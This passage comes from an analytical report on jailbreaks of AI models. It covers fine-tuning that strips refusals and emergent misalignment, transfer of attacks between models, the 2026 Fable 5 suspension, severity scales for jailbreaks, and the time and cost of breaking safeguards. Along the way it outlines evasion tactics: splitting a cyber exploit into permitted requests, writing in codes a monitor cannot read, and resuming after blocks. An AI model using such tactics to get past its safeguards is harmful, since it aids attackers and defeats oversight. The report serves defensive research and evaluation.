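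The effect spread much less in an image generator. After training on 200 requests for sexual images, the model produced harmful images for nearly 90% of sexual test requests, up from 56%. The increases for violent and disturbing images were smaller and less consistent. Russinovich and colleagues suggest that a language model already has the knowledge needed to answer harmful requests, so removing its tendency to refuse exposes all of it. An image model, by contrast, may never have learned to draw some of the prohibited content.

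In its summary of the work, Microsoft (2026) stresses that current safety training still meaningfully reduces harmful output in many real deployments. It advises companies that adapt a model to repeat their safety tests afterwards. Retesting matters even when nobody intends harm, because training on apparently harmless data also weakened a model's safeguards in earlier studies that Russinovich and colleagues cite.

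Training a model on unsafe examples in one narrow area can make it behave badly in many others, in ways that go beyond complying with harmful requests. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) called this "emergent misalignment". The finding suggests that a model's good behaviour in different areas can have a shared basis, so a developer can't assume that narrow training will have only narrow effects.

These results are the clearest evidence that guardrails can fail together, but they do not show that a jailbreak aimed at one guardrail will weaken the others. A jailbreak doesn't change the model's weights, so it doesn't affect later conversations. For a company that keeps its weights private, the results matter mainly if customers can retrain its models or someone steals the weights. If a model's weights are published, one person can retrain it and share a version that has lost most of its guardrails.

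### Spread from one model to another

Besides letting attackers search where no provider is watching, transfer means that one company's repair can leave the same weakness open elsewhere.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, studied how jailbreaks transfer among 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They combined 33 known attack methods with 313 harmful requests to make 10,329 inputs, and sampled ten responses to each input from every model. They defined an attack's strength on a model as its average score, and counted the attack as successful if its best response scored at least 0.5.

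To measure how similar two models were, they took 10,000 harmless prompts and found the 100 nearest neighbours of each prompt in each model's activations. If *G* and *G*′ are the sets of neighbouring pairs in the two models, their similarity is:

*m* = |*G* ∩ *G*′| / |*G* ∪ *G*′|

For example, if two models share 50 of their 100 neighbours for every prompt, their similarity is 50 shared neighbours divided by 150 distinct ones, or 0.33. Angell and colleagues rarely saw values above 0.5.

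Angell and colleagues found that a strong attack on one model was more likely to succeed on another, and that strength predicted transfer better when the models were similar. No highly similar pair showed weak transfer, although some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters. Attacks also transferred better after the researchers trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless requests. They conclude that jailbreaks exploit a flaw in how models represent text, which safety training can't fully fix, and recommend classifiers outside the model.

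Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, explain transfer differently. They distinguish attacks that change the input, such as the words of a prompt, from attacks that change the numbers inside a model. In their simplest example, two models give identical outputs for every input but arrange their internal numbers differently. A text attack must then have the same effect on both. If an internal change *δ* has the effect *w* · *δ* on the first model, its effect on the second is:

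*w* · (*Qδ*)

Here *w* converts the internal numbers into an output, and *Q* describes how the second model's arrangement differs from the first's. If *Q* is a random rotation, a change chosen for the first model will usually have a tiny effect on the second. With 4,096 internal numbers, the change of a given size that most affects the first model has, on average, only about 1.2% as large an effect on the second, and it is as likely to push the output in the opposite direction as in the intended one.

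Experiments supported the distinction, although real models differ by more than a rotation. Gupta and colleagues took 16 models that handle images and text, optimised text attacks on two at a time, and tested the attacks on the other 14. A single attack could succeed from 0% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. By contrast, attacks that replaced words with optimised numbers almost never transferred between independently developed language models. They did transfer between 13 versions of one Llama model that the researchers had trained further on different data.

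Angell and colleagues describe jailbreaks as exploiting representations that models share, while Gupta and colleagues found an average cosine below 0.05 between the activations of independently developed models. The two findings seem to conflict about how similar models are, but they use different measures. Nearest neighbours can match in two models even when the cosine between their activations is close to zero. In the same way, two maps of a town can show the same houses as neighbours even if one map has north at the top and the other has east, although moving "two centimetres up" would lead to different places.

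The two groups still disagree about why text attacks transfer. Angell and colleagues attribute it to similar representations, while Gupta and colleagues attribute it to models learning similar relationships between inputs and outputs. The imitation experiment doesn't settle this, because training one model on another's answers makes both its outputs and its representations more like the other model's. Under either explanation, a jailbreak could spread between companies' models, but the range from 0% to 100% means an attacker can't count on it.

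### An experiment that would settle the question

Researchers could measure spread directly by developing one attack for each behaviour and scoring it on every other behaviour. Let *M*ᵢⱼ be the success rate on behaviour *j* of an attack developed for behaviour *i*, and let *b*ⱼ be the rate at which the model complies with requests for *j* without any attack. The overall spread is then:

*s* = [average of *M*ᵢⱼ − *b*ⱼ over all pairs with *i* ≠ *j*] / [average of *M*ᵢᵢ − *b*ᵢ over all *i*]

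A value of 0 would mean that, on average, the attacks did not help with other behaviours, and a value of 1 would mean that they worked as well on other behaviours as on the ones they targeted. The table shows invented results for three behaviours.

| Attack developed for | Success on fraud | Success on malware | Success on weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 80% | 50% | 5% |
| Malware | 40% | 80% | 5% |
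| Weapons | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| No attack | 10% | 5% | 0% |

Here *s* is about 0.46, which suggests moderate spread. More importantly, the weapons attack works equally well on all three behaviours, while the other two attacks hardly work on weapons, and the average hides this. A provider in this position could treat a break in its fraud guardrail as fairly contained, but would have to treat a break in its weapons guardrail as general. Researchers should therefore publish the whole table as well as the average.

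Parts of this experiment have already been done. Hung and colleagues' grid is laid out the right way, but it uses one request per topic and specialist material instead of attacks optimised for each request. Ben-Tov and colleagues tested far more combinations, but they used one kind of attack on small models, and their main measure gives each string a single score across all requests. Russinovich and colleagues' results for 44 categories amount to one row of such a grid, for an attack that changes the model's weights.

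A full version of the experiment would need several separate searches for each behaviour, because iterative attacks vary much from one run to the next. Every search should have the same number of attempts, and people should check a sample of the judge's decisions in each category. The researchers should also test both the model alone and the complete service, because an attack might overcome the model's own refusals on many topics while a classifier blocks it on all but a few.

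They could then repair the weakness behind one attack and rerun all the searches. If attacks on the other behaviours became harder to find, patching could gradually build a general defence. If only the repaired behaviour became harder to attack, the provider would need a separate repair for each behaviour, and perhaps for each new attack on it.

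## How serious is a break that unlocks one behaviour?

Even when a break stays contained, the provider has to decide how urgently to respond. In June 2026 Anthropic and the US government disagreed about a single jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, and the dispute took the model offline for more than two weeks. They had no agreed way to measure how serious the jailbreak was, so Anthropic later proposed one.

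### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Project Glasswing partners, who used it for defensive cybersecurity. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the release several times and met no objection.

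On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report by its own researchers. They had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. According to Anthropic, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

Officials spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using them, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

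The government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

### Two accounts of one jailbreak

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the day of the suspension, said that the potential narrow jailbreak had revealed only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without any bypass. The company argued that recalling models over such findings would essentially stop all new releases by leading developers.

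Anthropic later reported that, in its tests, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the code that exploited one of the vulnerabilities.

The exploit code makes the jailbreak harder to describe as minor, as Anthropic does, because the company's classifiers are supposed to block exploit development. Anthropic still considers the case borderline because the technique gave access only to routine defensive work that weaker models could also do.

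The government took a more serious view. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) reports that the administration attributed the finding to a "highly credible trusted partner". An official told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same threat because none surpassed the bar set by Mythos. A source familiar with the government's thinking said Anthropic should have fixed the jailbreak or paused access, but had dismissed it as isolated.

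Anthropic assessed what the model had produced, while officials seem to have been more concerned about what it could produce without its safeguards. Even if one guardrail failure has a harmless result, the next could be worse. But that argument would apply to almost any jailbreak of a highly capable model, so a government can't use it to decide which ones justify a recall.

The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic’s Fable 5* relays a Semafor report, based on unnamed sources, that the government suspected a group linked to China of having already misused the jailbreak. The evidence for the suspicion was unclear, so the suspicion adds little to the case that the break was highly severe.

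Many security professionals sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request. In her company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argued that the model had done what defenders need and that this was not a guardrail bypass. Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’* that an attacker could use the same process to find vulnerabilities. However, the process did not unlock Mythos's most dangerous ability, which is to combine several vulnerabilities into a complete attack without human help.

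About 100 professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They wrote that models of this class were good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities but not uniquely so, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*.

### What outsiders checked

The comparison with weaker models is central to Anthropic's case and came from Anthropic's own tests. Moussouris read the Amazon report but describes no tests of her own. She wrote that she seemed to be the only outside expert who had read it, so the people who signed the letter were relying on their general experience with other models.

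The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards before and after the repair. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". It does not say that they confirmed the comparison with weaker models or measured how well the repair worked. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* says CAISI verified the repair's success rate, a claim Anthropic does not make.

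The government's case is even harder to check. Anthropic says the directive gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence.

Anthropic also says that thousands of hours of testing before the release, including by the US government and UK AISI, found no universal jailbreak. But CNAS, citing Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5, notes that UK AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and within days extended it to longer tasks carried out by AI agents.

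Even if Anthropic's comparison is accurate, it covers only the examples in the Amazon report. Moussouris says the researchers used code with publicly known vulnerabilities and code in which they had planted new ones. Weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, so these results gave an attacker little extra help. A more informative test would apply the technique to code with vulnerabilities that only the strongest models can find. If Fable 5 found those, the jailbreak would be much more serious than the examples in the report suggest.

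### The cost of the repair

Moussouris predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour without making the model worse for defenders. Anthropic then added a classifier that blocks over 99% of uses of the reported technique. The company says that in the remaining cases the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker.

Anthropic did not say how many more harmless coding requests the new classifier blocks. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had already complained about excessive blocking when the model first came out. In July, Moussouris argued in a follow-up post that the restored model was still slowing defenders down.

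Even a small rise in false alarms can affect many people, because harmless coding requests are so common. Suppose 100 of every million coding requests use the reported technique, and the new classifier stops 99 of them but also wrongly blocks an extra 0.5% of the other requests, or about 5,000. That might be acceptable if the 99 requests would have given attackers something new. If a weaker model would have answered them anyway, the classifier inconveniences thousands of people for almost no gain in security.

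### A scale for cyber jailbreaks

In July 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, on which it was working with its Glasswing partners. It rates a jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain (*G*) is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 is for results that match the work of experts or greatly speed it up, with severe consequences if someone misuses them. The score is lower if the attacker needs expertise to tell good results from bad ones.
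- Breadth (*B*) is how many targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponisation (*W*) is how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability (*D*) is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public technique gets the full score, while one that takes months of specialist work or that a trusted researcher keeps confidential scores 0.

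The assessor adds the four scores, and the total determines an initial level:

total = *G* + *B* + *W* + *D*, unless *G* = 0, in which case the level is CJS-0

The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

Adding the scores on such a scale makes sense if each score works like a logarithm. Suppose the harm from a jailbreak depends on the product of three numbers: how much it helps each attacker, how many tasks it works on, and how many people can use it. Adding the logarithms of these numbers gives the logarithm of their product. If the jailbreak doesn't help attackers at all, the product is zero however many people have it. A sum of scores can't show this, which is a good reason to treat zero capability gain separately.

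However, quite different jailbreaks can get the same total. One that scores 4 for capability gain and 1 on each of the other axes totals 7, as does one that scores 1 for capability gain and 2 on each of the others. The first gives a few skilled people a very dangerous ability, while the second gives slight help to many more.

Assessors can correct for this by raising the level above the initial result, but they may not lower it. Anthropic gives three example reasons to raise it: a single output is severe enough to require a response, no fix is available in the near term, or the jailbreak becomes significantly more dangerous when combined with others.

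This rule stops a company from calculating a high level and then explaining it away, but the company can still choose low scores at the start. Under Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, capability gain would be zero and the jailbreak would be CJS-0. Under the government's account, capability gain would be higher and the other axes would start to count. Anthropic officials had offered the jailbreak's relative simplicity as a mitigating point, but on the scale simplicity makes a jailbreak more serious once there is any capability gain. Using the scale would therefore have made clear where the two sides disagreed, but someone would still have had to test what the jailbreak added.

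### How the same output becomes less serious

Anthropic uses Log4Shell to show how a rating depends on when it is given. Log4Shell, which became public in December 2021, was a severe vulnerability in Log4j, a program that a lot of other software used to record its activity.

Suppose that in December 2021 someone had jailbroken a capable model and used it to discover Log4Shell, and that no other tool could have found the vulnerability. The jailbreak would have given the attacker a way into a huge number of systems that nobody knew to protect. Its capability gain would have been well above zero, and the other three scores would have added to the total.

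Suppose someone jailbreaks a model today and gets the same output. Every common scanner can detect Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero. The jailbreak is CJS-0 even if it is public and works on the first try. This doesn't conflict with the rule against lowering a level, because that rule limits adjustments to a calculated score, while a new assessment starts from the tools available at the time.

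Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes the same change more generally, noting that abilities considered advanced today may become ordinary defensive practice later. A provider that rated a jailbreak last year may therefore need to rate it again before deciding whether the fix still justifies its false alarms.

The shifting baseline can also hide a growing danger. Suppose five companies' models all have a jailbreak that reveals the same kind of serious vulnerability. Each company could correctly judge that fixing its own model would not stop attackers, who could get the same result from the other four, and so rate its jailbreak as low severity. But if all five reasoned this way, none would fix its model, even though fixing all five together could have worked.

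### Criticism and rival scales

Anthropic outlined the four axes when it redeployed Fable 5, and Resilient Cyber responded by comparing them with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which has scored software vulnerabilities from 0 to 10 for nearly two decades. CVSS gave people a common language, but many organisations used the score alone to decide what to repair first. The score does not reflect whether anyone is exploiting a vulnerability or whether attackers can reach the affected system. The US government has since replaced CVSS as the basis for federal repair requirements.

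Anthropic's axes likewise leave out where the model is running. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer service chatbot. Resilient Cyber also questions whether companies should maintain the system that rates their own models. It would prefer an independent body such as OWASP, a software security nonprofit that is developing a broader AI Vulnerability Scoring System. The critic is a founding member of that project, but the companies do have a conflict of interest, as the dispute over Fable 5 shows.

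CNAS proposes four axes for government use. Three of them (universality, unlocks and diffusion) roughly correspond to breadth, capability gain and discoverability. The fourth, depth, covers whether a jailbreak works only in a single exchange or also in long conversations and long agent tasks. Depth is a useful addition because a jailbreak that holds for a whole task could let the model carry out an attack, while one that works for a single answer leaves most of the work to the attacker.

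A scale from the bug bounty programme 0DIN gives much more weight to breadth. 0DIN's *Quantifying the Unruly* gives the formula:

score = 10 × (0.25 × *V* + 0.15 × *M* + 0.3 × *T* + 0.3 × *F*)

*V* is the share of tested companies whose models the jailbreak works on, *M* is the share of tested models it works on, and *T* is the share of subjects it works for. *F* is the average quality of the harmful output, from 0 to 1.

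A jailbreak that works on one of ten models, from one of five companies, and on one of ten subjects scores 3.95 if its output is perfect. A jailbreak that works on every model and every subject scores 7.9, twice as much, even if its output quality is only 0.3. This ranking may suit a bounty programme meant to reward widely applicable discoveries, but it would mislead a provider if the narrow jailbreak's one subject was an attack on a power grid. The formula also has no term for what existing tools can do, so it would not lower the score in the Log4Shell example.

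None of these scales has become a common standard. Anthropic still describes its own as an early draft.

### Whether narrowness limits harm

The argument that narrow jailbreaks are less serious is strongest when an attack needs many steps. Sharma and colleagues made this argument about novices who want to build weapons.

A simple way to write the additional harm from a jailbreak is:

*H* = Σ(*h*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ)

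The sum covers every behaviour *i* that the jailbreak unlocks. *h*ᵢ is the harm an attacker could do with that behaviour, and *b*ᵢ is the harm they could do without the jailbreak. The sum has fewer terms for a narrow jailbreak, but each term can be any size. A narrow jailbreak that adds 1,000 units of harm through one behaviour is ten times as serious as a broad one that adds 1 unit through each of 100 behaviours.

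A single unknown vulnerability in widely used software, such as Log4Shell in 2021, can expose many organisations, and an attacker needs the model to find it only once. For this reason, Anthropic's draft allows assessors to raise the level for one severe output even if the technique is narrow or unreliable.

One behaviour can also have many uses, as when an attacker has a model find vulnerabilities in one program after another. Anthropic's breadth axis partly accounts for this by counting targets as well as tasks. A label such as "narrow" accounts for it only if the provider says whether the label refers to what the jailbreak makes the model do or to where an attacker can use the result.

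Several narrow jailbreaks may also combine into something like a broad one. Suppose an attack requires six different tasks and each narrow jailbreak unlocks one. If 11 jailbreaks became public and each was equally likely to unlock any of the six tasks, they would have only about a 36% chance of covering the whole attack. An attacker could also search for a jailbreak for each missing task. If each search took 20,000 queries, finding all six would take 120,000, less than a fifth of the 660,000 that UK AISI used to find a universal jailbreak of Anthropic's classifiers.

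The real effort could be greater, because each search gives the provider another chance to notice the attack and the attacker has to fit the results together. It could also be smaller, because the attacker needs jailbreaks only for the tasks that the guardrails block. There may be many separate breaks to combine. 0DIN says it already held 11 jailbreaks before the one in Fable 5 made headlines, but this is the programme's own count, and it does not show how dangerous each jailbreak was or whether they would work together.

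Providers therefore need to assess open jailbreaks as a group as well as one at a time. Two jailbreaks that each deserve a low rating could together deserve a high one if the first gets the model to find a vulnerability and the second gets it to write code that exploits that vulnerability.

### How much ability a jailbroken model keeps

A jailbreak can also be less serious if it makes the model worse at its task. Researchers call this loss the jailbreak tax. Attackers often have to disguise a request, and the model may make more mistakes in its answer when it also has to process the disguise.

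Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, measured the tax on five Claude models. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, applied 28 jailbreaks to harmless multiple-choice questions from five biology and science tests. They tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result for each combination of jailbreak, test and model, as a careful attacker would. They defined the loss as:

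loss = 1 − (accuracy with the jailbreak / accuracy without it)

The table shows accuracy on three of the five tests. Results under jailbreaks are averaged over all 28 jailbreaks, and the last column averages the relative loss over all five tests. The researchers also ran Opus 4.6 at its maximum thinking effort, which lets it reason longer before answering.

| Model | Difficult science questions, without → with | Biology knowledge, without → with | DNA cloning problems, without → with | Average loss |
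|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 64.6% → 39.1% | 82.2% → 55.1% | 57.6% → 39.7% | 33% |
| Sonnet 4 | 70.2% → 51.4% | 85.5% → 73.8% | 63.6% → 44.7% | 24% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 74.2% → 56.6% | 86.4% → 77.8% | 66.7% → 48.4% | 19% |
| Opus 4.5 | 83.3% → 68.5% | 88.5% → 82.4% | 75.8% → 62.7% | 12% |
| Opus 4.6 | 85.9% → 70.9% | 88.7% → 83.5% | 75.8% → 62.7% | 11% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 92.4% → 87.3% | 89.9% → 87.8% | 97.0% → 73.2% | 8% |

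The strongest models lost the least performance, partly because they could decode disguised questions that weaker models could not. Losses also tended to be larger on tests that required more reasoning, but Zhu and colleagues treat this pattern as suggestive because they had only five tests, which differed in other ways.

Averages over 28 jailbreaks probably overstate how much model accuracy a capable attacker would lose, because the attacker can choose the best jailbreak. The automated attack that UK AISI developed reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only about 2% at maximum thinking effort, and it got past Anthropic's biology classifier on 92% to 100% of the harmful requests tested. Versions of the attack that evaded the classifier more thoroughly did not make the model less accurate.

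These results also help to estimate how much capability an attacker gains from a jailbreak. If a strong model scores *A* without a jailbreak and loses a share *d* of that under one, the attacker benefits only if *A*(1 − *d*) exceeds the score of the best model they can already use freely. On the difficult science questions, the jailbroken Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking effort scored 87.3% on average, compared with 83.3% for Opus 4.5 without a jailbreak. On the cloning problems it scored 73.2%, compared with 75.8%. An attacker with unrestricted access to Opus 4.5 would therefore have gained a little on the science questions and nothing on the cloning problems.

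The study is a limited guide to cases like Fable 5. It tested one company's models on harmless multiple-choice questions about biology, not on cyberattacks or long tasks, and most of the 28 jailbreaks do not get past Anthropic's current classifiers.

In a preliminary experiment, Zhu and colleagues set 30 open-ended biology tasks for a version of Opus 4.6 trained only to be helpful. The tasks required the model to use tools and direct other agents. Without a jailbreak, it scored 58.6%. Nine jailbreaks reduced its score by an average of 40% in relative terms, compared with 8% to 15% on the question tests. The automated attack from UK AISI also reduced performance much more than it had on the question tests, although the researchers attribute this to how they adapted the attack and expect that an attacker could do better. They advise developers not to assume that a jailbreak will reduce a model's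 ability unless they have measured the loss for that model, jailbreak and task.

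## Are attacks getting more expensive or cheaper?

A jailbroken model can keep most of its ability, so developers can't assume that a successful attack will be of little use to the attacker. They can still try to make success require more resources than an attacker will commit, which is Vassilev's goal for guardrails. The time skilled testers need to break developers' systems is some of the best public evidence on whether developers are getting closer to that goal.

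### How long experts need

Testers at UK AISI pose as attackers and look for universal jailbreaks. A jailbreak counts only if it extracts forbidden information about as accurately as a similarly capable model without safeguards would give it. By December 2025, the testers had found one for every system they had tested. Davies (2025) reported in *State of Jailbreaks* how much expert time this took, and called that time a rough metric. The institute gave more detail later that month in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

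| What UK AISI compared | Shorter time | Longer time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two leading systems released six months apart, on biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours | About 40 |
| Other harms and biological misuse, on the same system | 10 minutes | 5 hours | 30 |
| Recent systems from two providers, on biological misuse | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 10 |

The main evidence that attacks are taking more work is that the tester's time rose from 10 minutes on the older system to over seven hours on the newer one. The tester only had to find and apply an already public vulnerability on the older system, but had to develop a new jailbreak for the newer one. UK AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

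However, UK AISI does not name the two systems. If they came from different companies, that could explain part of the rise, since the time varied tenfold between companies even among recent systems. The institute's measure, whether the model complied, also does not show whether a novice could use the answers.

Biological misuse is better guarded against than other harms because companies have invested more in preventing it. Davies thinks this gap explains why a model can look robust in its developer's documents while people post successful jailbreaks online soon after its release. The seven-hour figure doesn't apply to attackers who want one of the less protected behaviours.

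FAR.AI, which published the talk, says in its summary that models with published weights are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Davies gave no such figure in the talk, saying only that there had been much less progress on open models. UK AISI found that open models took about as long to break as the less well defended closed ones. The time to a first break also understates the difference between open and closed models, because the developer of an open model cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded.

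More capable models tended to be only slightly more robust to attacks in a public competition. UK AISI compared each model's score on a benchmark of difficult science questions with how well it resisted the participants' attacks. The benchmark scores explained about 10% of the variation in resistance (*R*² = 0.097, a correlation of about 0.31). This effect is much too small to account for a 40-fold rise in expert time, although the competition measured success rates rather than time.

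A more capable model can be easier to attack if its safeguards don't improve with it. For example, an attacker could write in a code that the model understands but a weaker monitoring model does not. This is a practical version of the problem in Ball and colleagues' proof about filters.

The attackers were also improving during these tests. Davies says that every time defenders made progress, his team developed more sophisticated attacks, and he thinks a solution is a long way off. A defence that takes a team with two years of practice seven hours to break may therefore be stronger than one that took the same team seven hours when it started. The seven hours also exclude most of what the team had to learn beforehand.

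### Tests of newer models

UK AISI continued to find universal jailbreaks in 2026. The Decoder reports that the institute needed six hours to develop one for GPT-5.5 that worked on malicious cyber requests. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but the institute could not verify the final version.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes several rounds of testing in which UK AISI reported jailbreaks and OpenAI tried to fix them. UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. Some worked on long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and seemed to leave the model's abilities intact. OpenAI worked to block the specific jailbreaks before launch, but UK AISI expects that more testing would find similar ones. This account comes from OpenAI, and UK AISI's blog lists no separate post on the GPT-5.6 safeguards.

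A real attacker would probably have needed longer. OpenAI gave UK AISI the exact wording of its policies, the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and immediate feedback on how the classifiers labelled each attempt. These tests covered cyberattacks, whereas the seven-hour result was for biological misuse, so the two results don't form a trend. The cyber tests still show that, for testers with this much information, a large investment in cyber safeguards had not increased the time needed for an attack from hours to weeks.

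Testers had less success with Claude Fable 5.1. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to get it to reproduce exploits for known vulnerabilities. The testers found no universal jailbreak and did not get a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, they got a complete working exploit by splitting the task into permitted requests and having a weaker model supply the critical parts.

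Those 74 hours set only a loose lower limit on how long it takes, on average, to find a universal jailbreak. If testers like these find one every 25 hours on average, and discoveries are equally likely at any time, they have about a 5% chance of finding none in 74 hours. The true average could also be hundreds of hours. The results don't show whether Anthropic's or OpenAI's safeguards are stronger, because the testers, tasks and access differed.

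### Success over repeated attempts

Developers sometimes report how the success rate of prompt injection grows with the number of attempts. VentureBeat compared the safety documents of four companies in 2026 and found that only Anthropic reported this. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, and Google published no prompt injection results for its Gemini 3 models.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) used a benchmark that allowed 1, 10 and 100 attempts. With extended thinking, attacks succeeded about 9.6% of the time within 100 attempts, up from 6.0% for Opus 4.7. Anthropic retired the benchmark in July because its models had been scoring near the maximum for several releases. The replacement has more realistic scenarios but stops at 15 attempts, so it gives less information about persistent attackers.

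The table shows the results that Anthropic published for the new benchmark in September 2026.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best result for another company's model was 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most were between 24% and 53%.

The attacker did not adapt between these attempts, because the benchmark reuses 1,804 existing attacks unchanged. People wrote them for competitions run by the security company Gray Swan, which chose attacks that had worked on several models. Without adaptation, the success rates grow roughly as they would for independent attempts. If each attempt had a constant 0.4% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 3.9% within ten attempts and 5.8% within 15, slightly more than Anthropic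 measured for Opus 5.

A fixed set of attacks also becomes outdated. In July, the attack success rate against Opus 5 within 15 attempts was 2.0% on an earlier version of the benchmark. By September, Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and the rate for the same model was 4.8%. Anthropic had also changed its test setup, so the new attacks may not explain the whole increase. A falling success rate on an old set of attacks does not show that attacks have become more expensive.

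Anthropic also tests its models with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan. Gray Swan trains Shade on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then runs it on the same scenarios against the latest models without adapting it further. Shade gets 200 attempts per scenario. The table shows results with extended thinking, before and after Anthropic added probes meant to detect injected instructions in the material the model reads.

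| Model | Successful attempts, without → with probes | Scenarios with at least one success, without → with probes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% → 2.05% | 31 → 18 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% → 0.39% | 27 → 11 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% → 0.09% | 7 → 5 of 40 |

Fable 5.1 had Anthropic's best result against fixed attacks but did the worst of these three models against Shade. In the fixed benchmark's coding scenarios, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts only 0.3% of the time. The two tests use different scenarios, but the large gap between their results suggests that preparation can matter much more to an attacker than the number of attempts.

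Anthropic points out that real attackers usually can't practise on the exact system they will attack, and that repeated attempts make them more likely to be caught. In those respects Shade has an unrealistic advantage. But an attacker who could also learn from each failure against the current model might do better than Shade did.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 includes jailbreak tests in which the attacker adapts during a conversation. The company reports results for different attacker budgets and finds GPT-5.6 Sol similar to its recent predecessors. The tests leave out the classifiers and other safeguards around the model, so they don't show what an attack on the full service would cost.

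### Automation on both sides

Automation could make attacks cheaper by replacing expert time with computing time. The 2026 "Claudini" paper found that AI agents can devise attack-search algorithms stronger than those published earlier.

Developers use automation to find weaknesses before attackers do. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 processor to search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 and its safeguards. Even at an assumed price of $1 an hour, this would cost more than $700,000. OpenAI says it will keep running such searches while the model is in use.

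OpenAI measured the best jailbreak from this search on CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. With the safeguards on, the attacker at first succeeded on 10.0% of tasks. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, that jailbreak's success rate fell to 0%.

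This is good evidence that automated testing can lead to effective repairs. It does not show how hard a different jailbreak would be to find, and UK AISI still found universal jailbreaks in every round of its tests. OpenAI says that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and it aims to make finding them take considerable time and effort.

A developer has some advantages over an attacker. It can test the complete system without losing accounts, see why each attempt failed, and fix weaknesses before public release. But if both use the same search program, this head start helps only as far as the developer's searches find the weaknesses an attacker would find later.

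Anthropic has an automated attacker that imitates a human tester trying to carry out cyberattacks. It can make up to 400 calls to the protected model, is notified when the safeguards block it, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. Fable 5.1 resisted it about as well as Fable 5 did.

A long attack can take far fewer attempts if the attacker can resume after a failure instead of starting again. OpenAI argues that a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges, and that if each needs its own jailbreak, the attacker's costs rise exponentially. Suppose an attack needs ten exchanges and each attempt to get past the safeguards has a 50% chance of working. An attacker who must start again after every failure needs 2,046 attempts on average. One who can return to the last successful exchange needs only 20 on average, and this number grows in proportion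 to the number of exchanges. OpenAI's argument therefore depends on the service making it hard to resume after a failure, for example by banning the account.

### A simple model of the cost

Let *c* be the cost of one attempt and *p* its chance of success. An attacker always makes at least one attempt, and with probability 1 − *p* is back at the beginning. The expected number of attempts *N* therefore satisfies:

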